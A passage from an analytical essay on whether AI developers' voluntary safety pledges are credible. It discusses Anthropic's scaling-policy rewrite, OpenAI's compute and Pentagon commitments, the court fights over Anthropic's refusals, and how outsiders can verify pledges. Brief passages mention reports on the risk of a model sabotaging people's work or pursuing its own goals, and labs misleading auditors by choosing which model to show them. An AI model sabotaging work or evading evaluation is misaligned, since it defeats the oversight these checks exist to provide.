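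The cost of keeping a pledge can also grow after the pledge is made, for example as the developer gains customers. At F = 500, a credible developer with a pledge of strictness 60 would pay 120 to keep it, less than the 200 it would lose by breaking it. If growth doubles the cost per unit, keeping the pledge would cost 240, so the developer would break it. Patell and Guest describe a similar problem between states, which they call power shift. A penalty that looks heavy to a government today may look trivial once that government has become far more powerful.

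### Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, paired levels of dangerous capability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

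The pledge always had an exception. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was on course to cause imminent global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, of October 2024, made the exception much wider. If another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards while urging the US government to act.

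Anthropic loosened other terms before it changed the pause. In 2024 it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed tests. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic (2026) also admits to small breaches in the policy's first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal.

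Anthropic never had to decide whether to pause, but one demanding part of the policy did apply that May, and the company followed it. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, as a precaution when it could no longer clearly rule out the danger.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, opens with recommendations for the whole industry. Many of these had been Anthropic's own commitments. In the July 2026 wording, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges about these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

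| Subject | Up to version 2.2 | From version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training and deployment | Delay in two scenarios that depend on rivals |
| Theft of models by states | Stronger security at higher levels | A recommendation to the industry |
| Rivals with weak safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic starts lower and adds more if rivals do, or if it leads |
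| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, and a roadmap of non-binding goals |

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match that model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Anthropic judges the evidence in both cases, and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. The bar for "highly capable" is also high, requiring either a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost or a dramatic acceleration of AI progress that AI itself probably caused.

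Anthropic (2026) gives several reasons for the change in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case for action by others. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND considers its highest security standard, SL5, "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it will take help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to make compliance easy, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, put the competitive reason more bluntly in an interview with Time. NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* quotes him as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing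 ahead". NDTV also notes the Pentagon's deadline that week over military use of Claude, which Anthropic's post does not mention.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought it should, and it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, the power to request external reviews. The July version reduced the required readership of a completely unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It also clarified that Anthropic would not consider the threshold for automated research crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other obstacles kept the overall pace of progress steady.

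Anthropic has done at least some of what it now promises. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished an automated system for attacking its own safeguards nearly three months before the target date. It had been moderately confident of meeting that goal, and missing it would have had few consequences. In November it postponed early training of its next model from that month to January, which the policy did not require. Mathur reports that no safety incident had prompted the delay. Amodei describes recent measures like this as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

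### Bad faith, an over-strict pledge or a missing penalty?

The AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin cites version 3.0 as part of the evidence that Anthropic's conduct does not match its image. In a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei lists choices that cost the company money. He says that Anthropic's biological filters block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own laxer rules. He also says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defends the new policy on the grounds that the company needs flexibility.

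The public record does not show that Anthropic acted in bad faith by pledging a pause it never meant to carry out. The ASL-3 safeguards and the later delays were expensive, although Amodei is the main source for how expensive. Critics have better evidence about how Anthropic presented the pledge. Williams and Freund write that many people took the pause commitment as binding despite the footnote, and that Anthropic failed to correct them. Anthropic therefore received credit for a stricter pledge than it had written.

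The timing also supports the critics' case. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. Crossing it would have required the company to make a formal case that it had addressed the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it did not avoid the subject. But a company that decides when its own burdensome duties begin has a reason to interpret the evidence in its favor. Williams and Freund mention this incentive as one of the justifications for the rewrite.

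The pledge was too strict in the sense that Anthropic no longer wanted to make the sacrifices it required, and Anthropic's point about SL5 shows that at least one possible safeguard was out of reach. But the pledge never required the impossible, because a developer that cannot build a safeguard can still stop training. Anthropic objects that if it stopped by itself, less careful companies would take the lead. This is an argument that stopping would be harmful, and it may be correct. Williams and Freund find the collective-action problem real, and they prefer an honest revision to a pledge that Anthropic would have broken or used the footnote to avoid. They had already thought a pause unlikely.

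The missing penalty has the most evidence behind it, since it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Anthropic forfeited no deposit and faced no penalty from a contract or regulator when it withdrew. Williams and Freund document some loss of trust, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's stock market debut nine months later valued it at $2 trillion on the first day. The valuation doesn't measure the lost trust, but it suggests that Anthropic could bear the loss. In the model, a credible developer and a free-rider both drop a sufficiently strict pledge when withdrawing has so little consequence, so the withdrawal cannot show which of them Anthropic is.

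Amodei made a newer promise of the same kind in a November 2026 essay, writing that "we would stop" if Anthropic ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how Amodei would discover this or why he would then act on it. Nobody outside the company could detect a breach, because the promise depends on what Anthropic believes.

### Escape clauses at other developers

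OpenAI published its own exception in the April 2025 revision of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would do so only if it first rigorously confirmed that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledged the adjustment, judged that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

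OpenAI would decide whether it had met each condition, but its promise to acknowledge an adjustment has some value, because lowering its safeguards secretly would break that promise, and an employee or investigator who found out could prove it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, objects more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to the most dangerous class of capabilities. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written with legal duties in mind, says that the company will continue to use the Preparedness Framework and to change it.

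Google DeepMind's condition was broader than OpenAI's because it did not require a rival to release something dangerous first. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta reached a similar result through its definition of danger. In its February 2025 framework, it promised to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk it could not reduce, but only if the model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome. A model that merely matched what a rival had already released would be unlikely to qualify, so a rival's carelessness could free Meta from its promise without any separate clause.

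These conditions are defensible. If a dangerous capability is already freely available, one company's restraint may protect nobody, and a pledge that allows for this is more likely to survive. But rivals usually press hardest when restraint requires the most sacrifice, so such clauses tend to excuse a company just when its pledge would have required it to give something up. If a clause applies in four out of five cases that would otherwise test the pledge, the probability that the pledge ever binds falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the penalty needed to keep free-riders out rises from 500 to 2,500.

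### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

A developer has to keep a promise to spend resources month after month, so that promise should be easier to judge than a promise to pause in an emergency. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged to give it, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

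Fortune reported later that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI has not published figures that would settle the matter. The pledge was also open to dispute because it set no yearly amounts. A company could give the team very little in the first year and claim that it would make up the difference in the fourth.

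OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its safety team was specific enough to impress recruits but too vague for them to enforce. Outsiders couldn't see how the company divided its computing power, and staff had no contract entitling the team to a share. The staff best placed to detect a breach could do little except resign and speak out. A stronger pledge would have specified how much computing power the team would get each quarter and required an auditor to publish whether the team received it.

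### Trusts, boards and public benefit companies

A company whose managers may be tempted to break a pledge can give someone else power over the decision. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. This status protects directors who choose caution over profit, but it doesn't require them to do so in any particular case. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so members of the public who relied on a safety pledge cannot.

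A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation. xAI started as one in Nevada but had dropped the status by May 2024, as CNBC later reported. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, are ordinary companies whose founders hold most of the votes. A safety committee at either company could slow a decision, but the founders could replace the directors on it.

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to withstand that kind of pressure. The trustees hold no shares, and the company gave them the power to choose a majority of its directors. Under the current scaling policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If they want to proceed largely on the ground that rivals pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the trust must approve. The trust must also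 approve the choice of outside reviewers.

The board need only consult the trust about changes to the policy itself. The trust existed when Anthropic gave up its pause pledge and did not prevent the change, although the trustees may have agreed with it. The trustees' strongest power is their influence over who sits on the board, which could lead to individual executives losing their jobs. That would be a real penalty for the people who decide to breach a commitment, but outsiders cannot yet tell how readily the trustees would use this power.

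In November 2023, OpenAI's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. This showed that a board's legal power may have little effect when the employees and investors it depends on want the opposite, though the dispute was not about a broken safety pledge. A safety board that halted a popular release could face the same opposition.

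OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 gave outsiders more power to hold the company to its promises. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit foundation, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change in return for commitments from the company. A safety committee of the foundation's board can halt a release. Because OpenAI made these commitments to state officials, its directors cannot quietly rewrite them as they could a safety framework.

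Employees can make a breach harder to hide. Anthropic promises them anonymous channels for reporting violations of its scaling policy, protection from retaliation, and no non-disparagement terms that would stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. It sends reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one board member. About once a year, it commissions a third party to check whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer can find that Anthropic skipped a required step but does not judge whether a released model was safe.

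## Why a fixed line is easier to believe than a matter of degree

A categorical pledge, such as "we will not do X", sets a fixed line, with no weighing of pros and cons. A graded pledge, such as "we will apply appropriate safeguards", leaves the developer to judge how much is enough. The graded pledge may lead to better decisions, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when the developer has broken it. Anthropic's outside reviewers face the same difficulty, because they can spot a skipped step more easily than a poor judgement about safety.

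Lawyers face a similar choice between rules and standards. The legal economist Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), contrasts a ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour with a ban on driving at an excessive speed. He distinguishes the two by when the content of the law is decided. Legislators settle the content of a rule in advance, so a court only has to establish how fast the car was going. Under a standard, the court also has to decide afterwards what speed was excessive. Rules take more work to write but less to follow and enforce, so they make most sense for conduct that happens often. A voluntary pledge usually has no court to decide what "excessive" or "appropriate" means. The developer interprets its own words, so vagueness weakens a pledge more than it weakens a law.

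The table compares the evidence that would show a breach of three possible pledges.

| Pledge | Evidence of a breach | What the developer could still dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "We will not release a model until outside testers have had it for 30 days" | The dates of access and release | Whether the testers had the final version |
| "We will not let customers use our model in fully autonomous weapons" | A contract that allows this, or a weapon that runs on the model | What counts as fully autonomous |
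| "We will apply appropriate safeguards" | What the developer knew about the risk, what it did and what else it could have done | Almost everything, including whether an accident proves that the safeguards were inappropriate |

A fixed line can still depend on a matter of degree if it uses a word such as "fully". People would disagree about whether a drone is fully autonomous if a soldier has ten seconds to veto each target it selects, but they would have no need to argue if no one supervises it.

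Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* explains why it helps when everyone recognises the same line. He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate with each other, and most chose Grand Central Station at noon. He used the term "focal point" for a choice that people settle on because each expects the others to do so. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he applied the idea to war. Enemies can tacitly agree to use no poison gas, but an agreement to use only some would leave them guessing how much, where and when.

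Punishing a developer also takes coordination. One engineer who resigns over weak safeguards does the company little harm, but a hundred who resign together could stop a product. Engineers may disagree about when safeguards stopped being "appropriate", but if the company promised not to supply weapons makers, they can all respond to a contract that breaks the promise.

In the numerical model, a fixed line raises d, the probability that outsiders detect a breach, which requires them to learn what the developer did and agree that it broke the pledge. Suppose they learn of the conduct half the time. If they agree 80% of the time that it crossed a fixed line, d is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, as before, and a penalty of 500 deters free-riders from signing a pledge of strictness 40 or more. If the pledge is so vague that they agree only 20% of the time, d falls to 0.1, and deterring free-riders takes a penalty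 of 2,000. At a penalty of 500, a free-rider who signs the vague pledge expects to lose at most 25 and gains a reputation worth 100. Even a credible developer would break a vague pledge stricter than 25.

Clear wording doesn't help outsiders find out what a developer has done. If they find out only one time in ten, d is 0.08 even for the fixed line, and the penalty has to be 2,500.

### What a fixed line costs

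A fixed line forbids some harmless acts. A developer that promises 30 days of outside testing before every release must also delay an update that only repairs a security flaw, which leaves users less safe in the meantime. The pledge can still work as a signal despite this waste, just as schooling in Spence's model signals workers' ability without teaching them anything useful. But the waste makes the pledge harder for a credible developer to keep, with no benefit to the public.

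Developers may also have to draw the line before they understand the risk. For example, a promise to test every model before public release would not cover models used only inside the company, where they could help staff build more powerful ones. Once a line is public, a developer can also go right up to it and still truthfully claim to have kept its word.

Abandoning a fixed line also does a company more damage. It can relax "appropriate" safeguards a little at a time without contradicting itself, whereas if it breaks a "never", critics can quote the pledge for years. The prospect of that embarrassment helps make the pledge believable. But if the line turns out to be in the wrong place, the company has to either keep a bad policy or break its promise.

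These problems get worse when the line depends on a capability that nobody can measure well. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model whose ability to help a novice make a dangerous pathogen reaches 50 on some scale. The developer's test has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. A model with a true ability of 55 is over the line, but it will score below 50 about 31% of the time. If the developer runs the test three times, with independent errors, and reports only the lowest score, the model will pass about 67% of the time. Outsiders would see a clear line and a passing score, and might never hear about the other two tests.

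The developer could instead promise to release a model only if it scores below 35 on a single test that an outsider runs. The dangerous model would then pass only about 2% of the time. But a model with a true ability of 40, which is safe by the original definition, would fail 69% of the time. The new line is easier to enforce because outsiders can check a test score but can't check true ability. However, it also blocks many more harmless releases. Anthropic accepted a similar tradeoff when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

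### Anthropic's two refusals

A pledge not to supply a model for a particular use does not require a capability test. In 2026 the US Department of Defense made it very expensive for Anthropic to keep one such pledge.

The military had been a willing customer of Anthropic. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. In July 2025, Anthropic received a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave the department a looser usage policy than its commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. But the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of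 Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. In emails to the Pentagon, Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI would make possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every AI contract.

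Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He also threatened to obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. It said the latest contract language had "made virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses (Fortune, 2026).

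On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and on 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that full enforcement could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A loss that large would be at least ten times the most it could have earned from the original agreement. But the estimate is Anthropic's own, and Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that no court has awarded damages based on it.

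### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising them in public. She also held that the first law covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she saw no sign that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

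The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the second law, which covers a risk that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). His opinion accepted that the company may have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now treat any contractor as a risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials dislike.

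The judges also viewed some of the same evidence differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority relied partly on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency. Lin had discussed a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, noting that the agency was using the commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

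On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* The request was apparently still pending in early December. In the meantime, the Pentagon can exclude Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

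The two courts disagree about which of Anthropic's actions led to the punishment. Katsas blamed its refusal to accept "all lawful uses". Lin blamed its public criticism, and found that the government had not shown that it would have taken the same measures over the contract terms alone. If she is right, Anthropic could perhaps have kept its two lines and been punished much less if it had stayed silent. But an observer judging the company's character mainly needs to know what it expected to lose when it refused, and Hegseth had already threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it did not accept his terms.

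### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and publicly claimed three red lines. *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, lists them as mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. Anthropic had drawn only the first two.

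However, the contract included the phrase Anthropic had rejected. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause allowing the department to use the company's system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The two companies also planned to enforce their limits differently.

| Subject | What Anthropic sought | What OpenAI described |
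| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawful uses | All except two | All, with red lines protected by other terms |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No domestic surveillance of US persons; a separate contract for agencies such as the National Security Agency |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons; testing before use in autonomous systems |
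| Enforcement | A contractual ban | Cloud-only access, software filters run by OpenAI and staff with security clearance |

OpenAI argued that its red lines were more enforceable than Anthropic's, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. The argument had some merit, because Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was purely contractual. Lin found that Anthropic could neither enforce the policy by technical means nor see the military's prompts. If the Pentagon had signed Anthropic's terms and then secretly broken them, Anthropic might never have known. OpenAI says it can independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines by running and updating classifiers, programs that detect forbidden uses.

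But OpenAI's contract is less categorical than its list of red lines. The clause on high-stakes decisions covers those "requiring approval by a human decision-maker", so it applies only when other rules require approval. Another clause requires rigorous testing before anyone deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, but doesn't ban its use in them. Cloud-only access keeps the model off the weapon itself, though a networked weapon could in principle still receive instructions from it.

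In the model's terms, Anthropic wanted a line people could easily agree on, but it had little chance of learning that a customer had crossed it. OpenAI gave itself a better chance of seeing how the customer used its AI, but left more room to argue about whether a use was forbidden. Neither approach lets the public see inside a classified network, so outsiders would have to rely on OpenAI to disclose a breach by an important customer.

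### Principle, marketing or control?

The argument that Anthropic acted on principle rests partly on what it did in private. The emails examined by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California begin in December 2025, before the press coverage of early 2026, and contain the same objections Amodei later made in public. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic made concessions on most of its restrictions, which suggests it wanted the business, but kept two of them despite a threat to much more than one contract.

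Hegseth called the refusal "corporate virtue-signaling", and his under secretary, Emil Michael, accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations. The company benefited from the attention. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe a surge in public adoption of Claude, and the D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion after the exclusion. A free-rider that foresaw these benefits might have refused too. But Anthropic could not have counted on them in February, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with doubts about the risk of being associated with it. Publicity may have made the decision easier, but it only weakly explains why Anthropic accepted a threat of that size.

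The fight may have been more about who sets the limits than about surveillance and weapons. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that a Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's restrictions would not have blocked anything the department planned to do. MeriTalk quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly objects that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it reserves control over lawful uses.

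Michael also alleged that Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call for permission in real time whenever it needed an exception to a red line. If so, Anthropic's line was less fixed than it appeared, and the arrangement would have given the company a say in urgent military decisions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on those decisions beyond its usage policies. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

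Pentagon officials said they feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's behaviour, yet they let OpenAI run and update filters around its own model. This makes it harder to believe that they objected to technical interference itself. They may have been more comfortable with OpenAI because it had accepted all lawful uses in principle, which would fit a dispute over authority better than one over software.

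These explanations can all be partly true, since a company can believe in its limits, enjoy the publicity and want the final say over its product. Anthropic differs from its rivals because it kept the two restrictions after hearing the threat. Hegseth had told it that other suppliers never raised such concerns, and Harris and Cho report that xAI, Google and six other companies had reached agreements for classified systems by 1 May. But a developer that had never promised to refuse these uses did not break a pledge by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

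OpenAI's agreement is weaker evidence of whether it is a credible developer or a free-rider. A credible developer might sign because it trusts technical controls more than contractual bans, and a free-rider might sign because it can win the contract and still claim the red lines. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, but he runs a competitor and had just lost the business. OpenAI did tell the government Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk, which helped a rival and could have annoyed a new customer. A better test would come if OpenAI's filters blocked something the Pentagon insisted was lawful. Until then, outsiders have seen only Anthropic accept a loss to keep the red lines that both companies claim.

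Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it will hold those two lines, but much weaker evidence that it will keep its other pledges. On 24 February, the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic's revised scaling policy took effect without its earlier promise to pause development unilaterally. Refusing the two uses put government business and some other customers at risk, but Anthropic could keep developing its models. A pause would have stopped that work while its rivals continued.

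A company that keeps one difficult promise may be somewhat more likely to keep another. Suppose half of all developers would refuse the two military uses under threat, and 60% of those would also keep a pledge to pause, compared with 40% of the rest. Before the dispute, an observer would give any one developer a 50% chance of keeping a pause pledge. Seeing it refuse the Pentagon would raise that to only 60%.

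## How outsiders can check whether a pledge is kept

A penalty won't deter a developer that expects to get away with a breach. In the numerical model, where a pledge has a 50% chance of being tested by events, the penalty needed to keep free-riders out rises from 500 to 2,000 when the probability of detection, d, falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

A bigger penalty is a poor substitute for better detection, because outsiders sometimes wrongly conclude that a developer has broken its pledge. Suppose they do so 5% of the time when events test a pledge, and the developer then loses the full penalty. A credible developer would net 60 from a pledge of strictness 40 if outsiders never made this mistake. The table shows how much it nets at the 5% error rate.

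| Probability of detection (d) | Penalty that deters free-riders | What a credible developer nets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 500 | 47.5 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 4,000 | −40 |

In the last row even the credible developer refuses to sign, because it has too much to lose from a false accusation.

To detect a breach, an outsider has to see the evidence and be free to tell others about it. If an evaluator sees the evidence for 80% of breaches and can publish half of what it finds, the chance of detection, d, is 0.4. If the developer lets it see the evidence for only 40% and publish a quarter of what it finds, d is 0.1. What counts as evidence depends on the pledge.

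| Pledge | Evidence of a breach | Who can see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To test a model before release | Test logs, their dates and the version tested | Staff; outside testers, for the tests they run |
| To keep a safeguard switched on | Records of whether a filter checked each request | Staff; outsiders can probe the public product, but not models used only inside the company |
| To stop training | Activity on the company's computing clusters | Staff; a cloud provider, if the company rents its chips |
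| To protect model weights from theft | Access logs and the results of practice break-ins | Security staff and their contractors |

### Proof and secrecy

A training log that proves a company stopped when it promised to could also show rivals how the company trains its models. Brundage regards this as the basic difficulty in showing that AI development is benign, because the information needed may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. He is encouraged by arms control, where adversaries have inspected each other's nuclear weapons facilities, and by chemical factories, where inspectors look for weapons production without giving away trade secrets.

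He suggests several ways to ease the conflict. A neutral auditor could confirm a claim without publishing all the evidence. A law could require every developer to disclose the same information, so that no company would put itself at a disadvantage by going first. Rivals could also exchange information a little at a time, each waiting for the other to reciprocate before sharing more. How much developers need to share depends on how much doubt outsiders will tolerate.

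The comparison with chemical inspections is only partly reassuring, because chemical inspectors know which substances to look for. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), says that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Developers also have some reason to worry about leaks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models.

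### Reports, tests, audits and whistleblowers

A developer can publish a report that presents its test results and argues that a model is safe enough. Readers can look for gaps in the argument, but the developer chooses what to include. Outside reviewers can help if they see more than the public does. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts of its report on whether Claude might sabotage people's work.

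METR later reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic again shared unpublished material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support this argument. METR (2026) published its original review and an update, explained the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Such a review is a useful check on a company's reasoning, but the reviewers still depended on Anthropic to answer their questions honestly.

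Outside testers give a model questions or tasks and measure what it can do or how often it misbehaves. OpenAI says it has supported such tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. A developer can still limit a test by giving the testers little time or a version that differs from the final one. In April 2025 METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

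Rival developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. The models were already public, so the tests could not show whether either company had kept a promise to test before release. Even a thorough test may provide little evidence of how a model behaves in other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it was very difficult to draw conclusions beyond the specific settings of a test.

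*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announces a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks for proprietary models. In principle, a double-blind test lets testers hide their questions from the developer while the developer hides its model from them. That would make it harder to train a model to pass a particular test, but it wouldn't show whether the developer later switched off a safeguard.

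An auditor compares a company's records and what its staff say with a written standard, then gives an opinion on whether the company met it. Audits suit pledges to follow a procedure, such as Anthropic's promise of regular risk reports. The company can weaken an audit by choosing a friendly auditor or defining the task narrowly. The White House accord commits its signatories to using an independent auditor or evaluator but does not specify how the reviews should work.

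Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its records. Brundage describes a lab that deceives auditors by choosing which model to show them, which an insider is more likely to notice than an auditor. He proposes a global system of rewards for people who expose false claims, modelled on the bounties that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays for reports of fraud. But rewards could tempt people to leak trade secrets, spread false claims or create the misconduct they report. A company can discourage honest reports by restricting what staff know or by making them fear for their jobs.

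Several weak checks can work well together. If outside tests reveal 20% of breaches and whistleblowers independently reveal 25%, the two together reveal 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 40%. The necessary penalty is then 500, compared with 1,000 for outside tests alone. The benefit is smaller if the company can block both checks in the same way, for example by keeping a project secret from testers and most of its staff.

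### Evaluators inside the company

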